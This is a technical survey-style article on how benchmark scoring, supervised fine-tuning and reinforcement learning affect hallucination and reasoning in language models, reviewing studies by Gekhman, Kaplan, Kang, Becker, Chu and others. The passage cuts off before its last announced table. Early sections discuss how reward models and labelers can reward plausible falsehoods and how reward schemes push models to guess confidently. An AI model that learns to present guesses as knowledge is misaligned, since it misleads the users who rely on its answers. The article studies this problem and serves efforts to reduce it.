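Kalai and colleagues do not establish that scoring on public benchmarks causes finished models to hallucinate. They argue, plausibly, that developers in effect optimize benchmark scores whenever they choose data, architectures and algorithms, and the consistency experiment shows what such a developer could lose by reducing errors. But they present no case in which a developer dropped a method because it lowered accuracy, and they do not compare models developed under different scoring rules. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". It also released GPT-5-mini although the model was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so accuracy on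 that benchmark cannot have been decisive.

In the LessWrong close reading, the post's author asks why, if developers train for benchmark scores that reward guessing, the leading closed models have come to hallucinate much less while their scores kept rising. When the author repeated the question about Kalai's birthday in early tests of 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both acknowledged that they did not have the answer. DeepSeek's current model still made up dates, but it stopped when the prompt offered the option of admitting ignorance. The post covers only the preprint's abstract and introduction, and its author allows that the rest may contain answers. Developers can evidently resist the incentive to train models to guess, since hallucination rates have fallen substantially, as the *Nature* version acknowledges. That version claims only that accuracy scores hold back further progress.

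The same post suggests a cause that the analysis leaves out. Labelers and reward models can prefer a plausible falsehood, so training could reinforce falsehoods even if abstentions received fair credit, including falsehoods about facts stored correctly in the model's weights. Error penalties don't prevent this, because they only work when the grader notices the error. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as judges sometimes mark wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics, but their formal argument assumes correct grading. Training rewards can also favor guessing if they treat an abstention like a wrong answer, regardless of how public leaderboards score abstentions.

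The post also discusses whether developers could train models to guess only on exams. Open rubrics do this openly, since the prompt shows the model which situation it is in. But Kalai and colleagues admit that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to follow every rubric and still be too cautious, or not cautious enough, when a user asks a question without stating a threshold.

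Sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained is also crude. "Probably in autumn" is neither a full answer nor an abstention, and a long biography may contain thirty true statements and two false ones. Under the theorems, a text with one false statement counts as an error, just like a text that is entirely false. Search helps with many factual questions, but Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong scoring still favors a guess when a search finds nothing.

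## What happens when fine-tuning teaches facts the model does not know

The target answers in supervised fine-tuning may encourage a model to guess, even when every answer is true. People or models write these answers without information about which facts the base model has stored, so some answers will contain facts it lacks.

### The behavior-cloning conjecture

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described this problem in a 2023 talk. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he compared a pretrained model to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that turns the graph into answers. Suppose the training data include a question about the genre of Star Wars, with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the base model already has that fact, the example teaches it to answer questions with facts it has stored. Now suppose the data also include a question about the name of the spin-off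 film about Han Solo. If the base model has never come across *Solo*, the example trains it to produce a plausible title anyway.

Researchers call this kind of imitation behavior cloning. The model copies the behavior of somebody who knows the answer, without the knowledge behind it. Leo Gao made a similar argument in 2021 in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. A human expert who knows more than the model will ask for information less often than the model should. A model that imitates the expert therefore asks too rarely, guesses what it doesn't know, and treats the guess as confidently as if it were an observation.

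*Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023), an essay based on Schulman's talk, describes two things that may happen when a model is trained on an answer it doesn't know. The model may memorize that one answer, which Goldberg considers harmless but not very useful, since the aim is to do well on other questions. Or it may generalize and learn to make things up. Copying a stronger model's answers adds the opposite error, because the student also learns to abstain wherever the stronger model did, including on questions the student could have answered.

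The argument covers only questions that a model must answer from parametric knowledge, not tasks such as summarizing a supplied text. In the InstructGPT experiments, the SFT model hallucinated less than both the base model and the RLHF model, which a reader raised as an objection in a comment under the essay. But those experiments counted information that a model added to a supplied text, so they don't test the conjecture.

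Schulman and Goldberg both expected reinforcement learning to correct the problem. During reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and made-up ones are usually wrong and score badly, so in the long run training should favor stored facts and abstention. But Goldberg notes that if the model never writes "I don't know", there are no abstentions to reward, so developers may first have to teach it to abstain through SFT. The reward must also be high for correct answers, fairly low for abstentions and strongly negative for errors. Schulman acknowledged that OpenAI's reward model at the time, which was trained on comparisons, did not provide such a signal, and that labelers often lacked the information to check a claim.

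### Measuring the effect of unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the conjecture on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. They used short questions generated from the database Wikidata, covering 12 relations such as where a place is or who founded an organization.

They first had to find out which answers the model knew. Their method, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), puts each question to the base model in ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen example questions and answers. For each prompt, it collects one greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers generated with some randomness. The resulting 170 answers determine which of four categories the question belongs to.

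| Category | Definition | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The greedy answer is right for all ten prompts | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | The greedy answer is right for some prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | The greedy answer is never right, but a random sample sometimes is | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
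| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The Unknown label proved reliable. After fine-tuning on other questions, no version of the model got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size in which the share of Unknown examples ranged from 0% to 100%, with the other three categories pooled as Known. They first measured test accuracy at the early stopping point, after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the data), when accuracy on separate development questions was highest. They measured test accuracy again at convergence, after 50 epochs, when the model reproduced every training answer. None of the test questions appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned before fine-tuning.

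Accuracy fell as the share of Unknown examples rose, however long the training lasted. Because the sets had a fixed size, more Unknown examples also meant fewer Known ones, so the model might have lacked useful examples. To check this, the researchers deleted the Unknown examples from each set and trained on what was left. At early stopping, removing them made almost no difference to accuracy. At convergence, models trained with the Unknown examples were clearly less accurate than those trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples.

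The timing explains this pattern. The model fits Unknown examples much more slowly than Known ones, and at early stopping it had fitted most of the Known examples but few of the Unknown. Gekhman and colleagues summarized the relationship with a linear regression on results from every epoch:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}.$$

Here $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown training examples that the model currently gets right, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy ($R^2 = 0.86$). For a training set that is half Known and half Unknown, it gives an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has fitted all the Known examples and none of the Unknown, and 36.4% when it has fitted both. The actual accuracy was a little higher but fell by about the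 same amount, from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% at convergence.

Training only on Unknown examples did the most damage. Accuracy fell from 37.5% at early stopping to 25.8% at convergence. On HighlyKnown test questions, which the base model had answered correctly with all ten prompts, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Memorizing unknown answers is therefore harmful, contrary to what Goldberg had supposed.

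Fine-tuning worked best with MaybeKnown examples, which the model knew less firmly than HighlyKnown ones. They gave a test accuracy of 43.6%, which barely changed by convergence. HighlyKnown examples gave only 40.5%, mainly because the model then did worse on MaybeKnown test questions.

The damage also extended to seven relations that were absent from training, though the coefficients were smaller (+3.2 and −3.0). Learning the locations of unfamiliar places can thus make a model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned to give ungrounded answers in general, as the conjecture predicts.

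Either early stopping or filtering out the Unknown examples avoided most of the harm in this experiment. Replacing the answers in those examples with "I don't know" also prevented the decline between early stopping and convergence. But early stopping may work less well in ordinary instruction tuning, which mixes many tasks with different best stopping points.

Filtering does not protect every stored fact either. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-7B only on MaybeKnown facts. Of the 34,426 facts that were HighlyKnown before training, 79% stayed in that category and 9% dropped to WeaklyKnown or Unknown. Some of this is noise, since the random prompts can move a fact between categories even without training. Of the WeaklyKnown facts, 31% moved up at least one category, although none of them was in the training data.

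The distribution of unknown facts also matters. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that, in experiments on invented biographies, hallucination depended more on how unfamiliar a particular type of fact was than on the overall share of new facts. Models hallucinated more when every fact of one type was new. A regression on the overall share, like the one above, would not detect this effect.

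### Why known facts get lost

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested three explanations for the loss of known facts. The first is behavior cloning, in which the model learns to answer regardless of what it knows, so any unknown facts should do similar damage. The second is limited capacity, in which new facts push out old ones as the model fills up, so damage should be widespread and grow with the number of new facts. The third is interference, in which facts about similar things share internal representations and storing one alters similar ones, so damage should be concentrated where new and old names are alike.

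They first reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. Accuracy on held-out HighlyKnown facts peaked at 93% in the first two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Without the unknown facts, it stayed at about 96%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11 to 12 points below comparable baselines trained without unknown facts. Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less firmly. On held-out MaybeKnown facts, the small model's accuracy dropped from 64% to 43%.

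To distinguish between the explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had name-like identifiers made from pieces of real names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all of them, in sets ranging from a thousand to a million. After it learned a million name-like places, its accuracy on held-out known facts fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, the drop was between 0 and 4 points at every set size.

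Replacing one or two pieces of each name-like identifier with random tokens gave intermediate results. The table shows the loss after training on 10,000 invented places. The similarity column gives the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of the invented and real places before fine-tuning (1 means the same direction).

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts |
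|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple model of memory shows why similarity would matter. Suppose the network stores each fact by linking a vector $k_x$ for its subject to a vector $u_y$ for its answer, and that all these links add up in one matrix:

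$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, k_x^\top,$$

where $f(x)$ is the stored answer for subject $x$. To answer a question about $x$, the network gives each candidate $y$ the score $u_y^\top W k_x$ and picks the highest. One training step on a new fact, with subject $j$ and answer $a$, adds approximately $\eta\,(u_a - \bar u)\,k_j^\top$ to the matrix. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. For an old subject $h$, the score of candidate $y$ then changes by

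$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle.$$

The last factor is how similarly the model represents the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the model's score for Greece as the location of Milan, in proportion to this similarity. After enough such steps, Greece can overtake Italy. For a weakly stored fact, the correct answer starts with a smaller lead, which fits the larger drop for MaybeKnown facts.

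Kaplan and colleagues offer this account as qualitative, and the measured similarities do not fit it numerically. In their derivation, total interference grows with the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old one. The cosines above would give a total of at least 200,000 for a million random identifiers and at most 10,000 for 10,000 name-like ones. Yet the random identifiers did less damage, about 4 points against 10.3. The cosines rank the kinds of name correctly when the number of facts is fixed, but they can't be a direct measure of the overlap that causes forgetting.

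Limited capacity explains these results poorly, since a small model stored a million facts under random identifiers and lost almost nothing. Behavior cloning also explains the lost knowledge poorly, because the model practiced answering unknown questions equally often with both kinds of name. It remains a possible explanation, though, because a model can easily tell "Loc_fcfb46ee" from the name of a real city, and a habit of guessing might stay confined to questions with such identifiers.

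*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* independently supports the interference explanation. It reports that learning new facts weakened the model's attention to the key names in a question, and that the disruption spread to similarly worded contexts. It is less clear whether interference explains the losses that Gekhman and colleagues found on unrelated relations. Kaplan and colleagues used only four relations in their main experiment and one in the experiment with invented places, and they always tested known facts from the same relations. The smaller losses on unrelated relations could come from weaker interference, a general habit of guessing, or both.

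### Learning new facts while keeping old ones

If interference is the main cause, it should be possible to add facts without losing so many. Kaplan and colleagues did this with self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one epoch, froze a copy of it, and then trained on the full mixture with a penalty for moving away from the copy's token probabilities. The penalty is a KL divergence, as in RLHF, but computed on the training examples instead of on answers the model generates. Penalizing changes to the weights helped much less, and left accuracy on known facts between 80% and 83%.

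In another experiment, fine-tuning updated only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and froze the feed-forward layers, which store much of a model's factual knowledge. The model learned the question format but hardly any new facts.

Finally, they applied the same methods to 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. Schulman had said that this kind of training would teach smaller models to hallucinate. The last column of the table gives the share of replies that a language-model judge preferred to reference replies, with ties counted as half.

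| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | New facts learned | Known facts kept | Alpaca: known facts kept | Alpaca: replies preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% | 86.0% | 47.2% |

In the controlled experiment, self-distillation cut the loss from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. The Alpaca results point the same way but are much less certain. The factual test had only 229 questions, so the 2.6-point drop from the base model to standard SFT is about six questions. The drop from the highest accuracy reached during training (86.9%) is 7.4 points, or about 17 questions.

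The benefit of training only the attention layers also needs to be confirmed on larger models. Kaplan and colleagues write in an appendix that updating the whole attention block is not enough to prevent forgetting, which contradicts their figures for the small model.

### Questions the model cannot answer

These experiments concern facts that a model knew before fine-tuning. Schulman's conjecture also covered what a model does when it has no answer, and the evidence for behavior cloning is much better on that question.

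Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, reasoned that a model can't connect an unfamiliar question to its target answer through anything it has stored. It can still lower its training loss by learning what the answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. The best it can do is a single "blind guess" for all of them,

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i),$$

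where $s_i$ is the training signal for example $i$, either a target answer or a reward. At test time, the model should fall back on the same guess whenever a question is unfamiliar.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions that had options A to D. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, the correct answer was B for half of the unfamiliar questions and C for the other half. Both fine-tuned models favored the right letter on familiar questions. As questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even split over the four letters, and the second's approached 50% B and 50% C. The unfamiliar examples had therefore shaped how the models guessed, even though every answer in the training data was correct.

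Kang and colleagues also tested the claim about reinforcement learning. They trained models with PPO, giving +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. As questions became less familiar, the models increasingly guessed if abstaining also earned −3, but increasingly abstained if it earned 0. As with benchmark scores, the rewards set a confidence threshold for answering, which is 0% when abstaining earns −3 and 60% when it earns 0.

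Reinforcement learning can teach a model to abstain, as Schulman expected, but only if the reward ranks an abstention above an error. Supervised fine-tuning can also teach this, although Goldberg held that it couldn't because nobody knows what the model knows. Kang and colleagues first tested the base model on each question to find out, then fine-tuned it to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar ones. The model learned to abstain on other unfamiliar questions as well. It did not learn to do so when the same number of "I don't know" targets were assigned without regard to familiarity.

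The same mechanism affects reward models, which also have to score unfamiliar claims. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 answers scored for factual accuracy. These included true claims that Llama 2 could not check, and the reward model learned to give high rewards to unfamiliar claims in general. They trained another on Llama 2's own answers, in which unfamiliar claims are usually wrong, so it learned to give such claims low rewards. The table shows the share of true claims in Llama 2's answers after each kind of training.

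| Training | Biographies | Book and film plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| RL, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| RL, reward model trained on Llama 2's own answers | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the cautious reward model produced far fewer false claims than the SFT model and at least as many true ones, so the gain did not come from leaving out true claims.

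### Keeping targets within the model's knowledge

The loss of facts and the guessing both suggest limiting fine-tuning targets to what the base model already knows. Making the targets more factual is not enough. Gekhman and colleagues cite work in which a model trained on targets written with the help of retrieved documents was less factual than one trained on targets the base model had written itself.

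Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared several ways of doing this on real instruction data, 3,468 prompts with answers written by volunteers. The strictest method, Recall Rewrite, split each answer into individual claims. A stronger model wrote five questions about each claim, and the base model answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got an answer that supported it and no more than two got one that contradicted it. With Qwen3-4B, about 79% of the claims that needed factual knowledge passed. The stronger model then rewrote the answers without the claims that failed, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little remained.

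A milder method, UNIT<sub>cut</sub>, deletes claims that the base model gives a low probability. The table shows results on 500 WildHalu prompts about a wide range of real people, places and things, and on 500 prompts requesting biographies.

| Qwen3-4B after | WildHalu: claims supported | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 8,059 (76.6%) | 2 | 5,061 (36.0%) | 4 |
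| UNIT<sub>cut</sub> | 8,111 (81.2%) | 0 | 5,043 (45.1%) | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 6,157 (84.2%) | 55 | 2,561 (56.2%) | 252 |

Recall Rewrite made the model more accurate largely by making it say less. On biographies, it cut unsupported claims from roughly 9,000 to 2,000, but it also halved the number of supported claims, and the model refused half of the requests. Becker and colleagues also report that the model's score rose from 34% to 76% on a version of FActScore that counts a refusal as fully supported. UNIT<sub>cut</sub> achieved a smaller improvement with almost no loss of supported claims, so not all of the benefit depends on refusing.

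Becker and colleagues tested whether unknown claims were the cause by building three training sets with the same prompts, 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They varied only which factual claims they kept in the answers.

| Known share of factual claims | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |

All three models were trained on 302 refusals, but only the one whose training answers stayed within the base model's knowledge refused often. This fits Kang and colleagues' account, in which a model has no consistent response to learn if some unfamiliar prompts in the training data lead to a refusal and others to a confident answer. It also shows that behavior cloning matters in long answers as well as in trivia. The 50% and 0% sets gave nearly equal results, unlike the steady decline that Gekhman and colleagues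 measured. This suggests that removing only some of the unknown claims may achieve little. The comparison is imperfect because answers in the 0% set contained fewer claims (12.6 on average, against 16.5).

Testing every claim this way is resource-intensive, and Becker and colleagues see Recall Rewrite more as a diagnostic tool than as a method for large datasets. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) leaves the targets unchanged and instead reduces the model's confidence in poorly supported factual tokens during training.

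### From small experiments to large-scale fine-tuning

The models with a published size in these experiments had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. A larger model stores more facts, so fewer of the claims in a given dataset would be new to it. It may also memorize the new ones in fewer passes over the data. None of the studies measured the net result of these two effects.

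The largest losses of known facts came from unusually long training on isolated facts. Gekhman and colleagues trained for 50 epochs, until the model had memorized every answer, and most of the damage came after a careful developer would have stopped. Instruction tuning seldom runs that long, and the net loss was slight in the five-epoch Alpaca experiment. The 25.8% figure is therefore best read as evidence about the mechanism, not as a forecast for a normal training run.

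Guessing on unfamiliar questions is more likely to carry over to ordinary fine-tuning, since Becker and colleagues found it after standard SFT on general instructions. Training Qwen3-4B on the much larger Tülu 3 dataset did not remove the problem, as 34.4% of the model's claims in biographies were supported, about the same as with the small dataset. Gekhman and colleagues note that the Llama 3 team tried to address the risk by aligning its instruction-tuning examples with what the model had learned in pretraining.

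Training after SFT can change the result considerably. Becker and colleagues tested the published stages of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. The share of claims in its biographies that were supported rose from 30.7% after SFT to 45.7% after DPO and 51.8% after RLVR, while refusals rose from 9 to 200 and then 229 out of 500. Applying only Recall Rewrite to the same base model produced 47.3% with 120 refusals. Nobody has yet tested whether its benefit would persist through those later stages or add to theirs.

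## Learning to reason by imitating worked solutions

The answer to a mathematics problem can be worked out from the question, unlike a fact such as a stranger's birthday. A worked solution shows the steps, and a model that learns to write such steps may be able to solve problems it has never seen.

In SFT for reasoning, each training example has a problem, a chain of thought and a final answer. The solutions usually come from a stronger teacher model. A developer samples several for each problem, keeps those that end in the right answer (rejection sampling), and trains a student model to reproduce them. Researchers call this distillation too, although the student is trained only on the teacher's text and not on its token probabilities.

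### Matching tokens and checking steps

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, that training on long solutions forces a model to learn how problems are solved rather than surface patterns. The loss alone can't guarantee this because it doesn't measure whether each step follows from the ones before it.

In one card game, the player must combine four numbers to make 24, using each number once. For 1, 2, 3 and 4, one solution is (1 + 2 + 3) × 4 and another is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4. If the training target is the first, SFT shifts probability away from the second, just as it does from 1 × 2 × 3 + 4, which equals 10. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) describe this as a weakness of SFT on problems with several correct solutions in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*. A program that calculates the result would reward both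 correct formulas.

Rejection sampling by final answer can still keep solutions that reach the right answer through an invalid step. The survey by Yu and colleagues cites an experiment in which choosing examples by the relevance and coherence of their steps gave better results than filtering by final answer.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose that a model gets each step right 95% of the time, that its errors are independent, and that it never repairs one. The chance that a ten-step solution contains no error is

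$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

Now suppose the model notices and repairs 80% of its errors. Then only 1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the chance of success over ten steps rises to $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. The difference grows as solutions get longer.

| Steps | No errors repaired | 80% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

Self-correction therefore violates the first calculation's assumption that one wrong step ruins everything after it. Imitation can violate the independence assumption with the opposite effect, because one error can make the next more likely.

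A polished solution contains no mistakes, so it gives the student no examples of recovery. The survey reports that models trained only on ideal shortest paths failed to learn to backtrack, while models trained with RLVR did. Keeping errors and their corrections in the training data may help, but the survey's evidence conflicts. One study found that such data can teach verification and backtracking. Another found that imitating solutions with "aha moments", in which the writer suddenly changes course, can make a model worse. Even with such data, the student practices on the teacher's mistakes, which may differ from its own.

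### Copying a stronger model's style

Early attempts at distillation suggested that student models learned mostly style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, mainly from conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Yet on tests of academic knowledge (MMLU), factual questions (Natural Questions) and programming (HumanEval), the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, one imitation model laid out its answer as ChatGPT did, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but got the content wrong.

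Narrow imitation worked much better. After training on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in Natural Questions, the student improved substantially on that test. Starting from a larger base model helped more than adding training conversations. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that broad imitation would need far more, and more varied, data than anyone had collected.

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small dataset should be enough for that later training, and the researchers used just 1,000 prompts and responses.

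Both results predate today's reasoning models, which write long chains of thought. Later experiments partly support the hypothesis. According to the survey, fewer than 1,000 carefully chosen solutions can often bring out strong reasoning, and even ten solutions with corrupted content improved one model substantially. Scrambling the structure of the solutions did more damage than corrupting their content. But *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) cites other work that found formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more. So the hypothesis seems to hold for format, but only partly for reasoning.

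### Memorizing the rules

A model that has learned to reason should cope when the rules of a task change. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested this on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with two tasks. In GeneralPoints, the card game described above, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In V-IRL, a navigation task on real city streets, the model learned to give compass directions such as "northeast", and the test required relative ones such as "slightly left". The prompt stated the new rule in both tasks.

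After a first round of SFT, the researchers continued training with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal computation for each. The table shows the share of games solved or navigation steps chosen correctly under the new rules.

| Task | Starting point | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
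| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

SFT made the model worse on every version, and reinforcement learning made it better, though only slightly in the card game. That gain also depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checker. Performance under the new rules improved by 6 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 with one round.

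Chu and colleagues also found limits to reinforcement learning that their title omits. On the card game, it failed completely without SFT, because the base model wrote rambling answers from which the checker couldn't extract a formula. It also couldn't restore performance under the new rules when they applied it to a model that had already had too much SFT.

### Why the models failed under new rules

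In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated the card experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models to answer with "up", "down", "left" and "right". When they then told the models to use other symbols, such as numbers, the success rate fell to zero.

To find out why, they built a fake version of the test in which the prompt asked for numbers but the checker accepted only the old words. Qwen2.5-7B, which had solved none of the puzzles with renamed moves, succeeded on 93% in the fake version. It could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instruction. Because the instruction had never varied in training, the model could learn the task without using it.

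Lin and colleagues then tried two remedies, varying the instructions during training and replacing bare answers with chains of thought. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's success rates.

| Training | Sokoban, moves as numbers | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, J/Q/K = 11/12/13 | Five cards instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0% | 19% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT on answers, varied instructions | 89% | 9% | 7% | 1% |
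| SFT on chains of thought | 80% | 28% | 86% | 26% |
| SFT on both | 98% | 40% | 89% | 29% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 69% | 10% | 80% | 22% |

Varied instructions fixed the failures on renamed moves but did not help with harder problems, which needed worked solutions. For Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning still did better with five cards, at 37% against 23%. Xie and colleagues' experiments on logic puzzles, which Lin and colleagues cite, fit this pattern. Models trained on bare answers carried some ability over to other difficulty levels but failed badly when the instructions changed, and chains of thought helped more as the puzzles got harder.

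These results show that SFT does not have to produce memorization, but they don't show that it can replace reinforcement learning. The chains of thought came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning, so the student was imitating solutions that reinforcement learning had helped to find.

### How much data, and from which model

SFT has a clear advantage when the base model is weak. In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained four models that read images and text, using problems from the same source for both methods. The table gives average accuracy on four visual mathematics tests. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and skips problems whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong.

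| Model | Before training | SFT | GRPO | DAPO | SFT, then DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3% | 33.0% | 31.4% | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% | 47.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5% | 49.6% | 47.8% | 49.7% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9% | 53.6% | 54.2% | 56.0% | 55.9% |

A weak model seldom produces a correct answer, so reinforcement learning has little to reward. SFT instead trains it on solutions from other models, in this case ones with 7 and 32 billion parameters. SFT on 2,000 examples did about as well as GRPO on 20,000, though SFT then leveled off while GRPO kept improving with more data.

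Transfer to other subjects seems to take more than imitating one correct solution per problem. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of task, including science and planning. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem matched reinforcement learning in mathematics but did worse on the other tasks.

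That comparison favored reinforcement learning, which had used eight attempts at every problem. When Hou and colleagues trained SFT on as many solutions as reinforcement learning had sampled, about 138,000, SFT did as well as reinforcement learning on the other tasks. Around 98,000 of those solutions had wrong answers, yet adding them improved the results. They suggest that these solutions still contain useful correct steps. The larger datasets also included more examples of rare solution methods, and models trained on them used these methods more often.

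The source of the solutions also mattered. With one solution per problem, the student did better on the other tasks when it imitated a version of itself trained with reinforcement learning than when it imitated the stronger Qwen3-14B. The best mixture took 70% of its solutions from the student's own version and 30% from Qwen3-14B. With the full 138,000 solutions, a 90/10 mixture beat reinforcement learning.

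Some of the gap in this experiment is probably due to answer format rather than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the model that had imitated Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the model must often have failed to give an answer that the grading program could read.

Other evidence favors training data close to what the student would write. In the visual experiments by Yu and colleagues, training on solutions from the student's own model family preserved performance on other tasks better than training on solutions from other sources. The survey describes a study in which chains of thought paraphrased by a language model worked better than ones written by people, even when the paraphrases contained errors.

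*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) attributes this to how far training moves the model from its starting point. With either method, forgetting depended on that distance, measured as the KL divergence on the new task. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so it tends to find a nearby solution. SFT moves the model towards its training targets, even if another correct answer is closer. In a small network where the researchers could calculate the closest correct distribution, SFT towards it did better than reinforcement learning. However, KL divergence may not fully explain forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the two methods on science questions and found that SFT learned faster but disrupted more of the internal circuits behind the model's earlier abilities.

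Developers can also change the loss. Jiang and colleagues describe a method that multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model assigns to that token, so that SFT pushes the model less strongly towards improbable targets. According to the survey, such methods can suppress the learning of new facts, because the model also assigns low probability to unfamiliar facts.

### When SFT goes on too long

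Jin and colleagues repeated the card experiment with the same Llama model as Chu and colleagues, but tested it throughout SFT. Accuracy under the new rules peaked at training step 140 and then declined, while accuracy under the training rules kept rising. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the lost accuracy but generally did not exceed the early peak. Chu and colleagues began their comparison after that peak, so their results understated SFT's best performance. However, the loss on the training task did not reveal the peak, and a developer who doesn't know how the rules will change can't easily tell when to stop.

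Recovery was possible only when reinforcement learning started between steps 420 and 1,200. In that range the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the training problems, which gave a useful mix of successes and failures.

The researchers also ran a more realistic sequence of SFT on a large set of reasoning examples followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The table shows Qwen-2.5-7B's scores outside mathematics.

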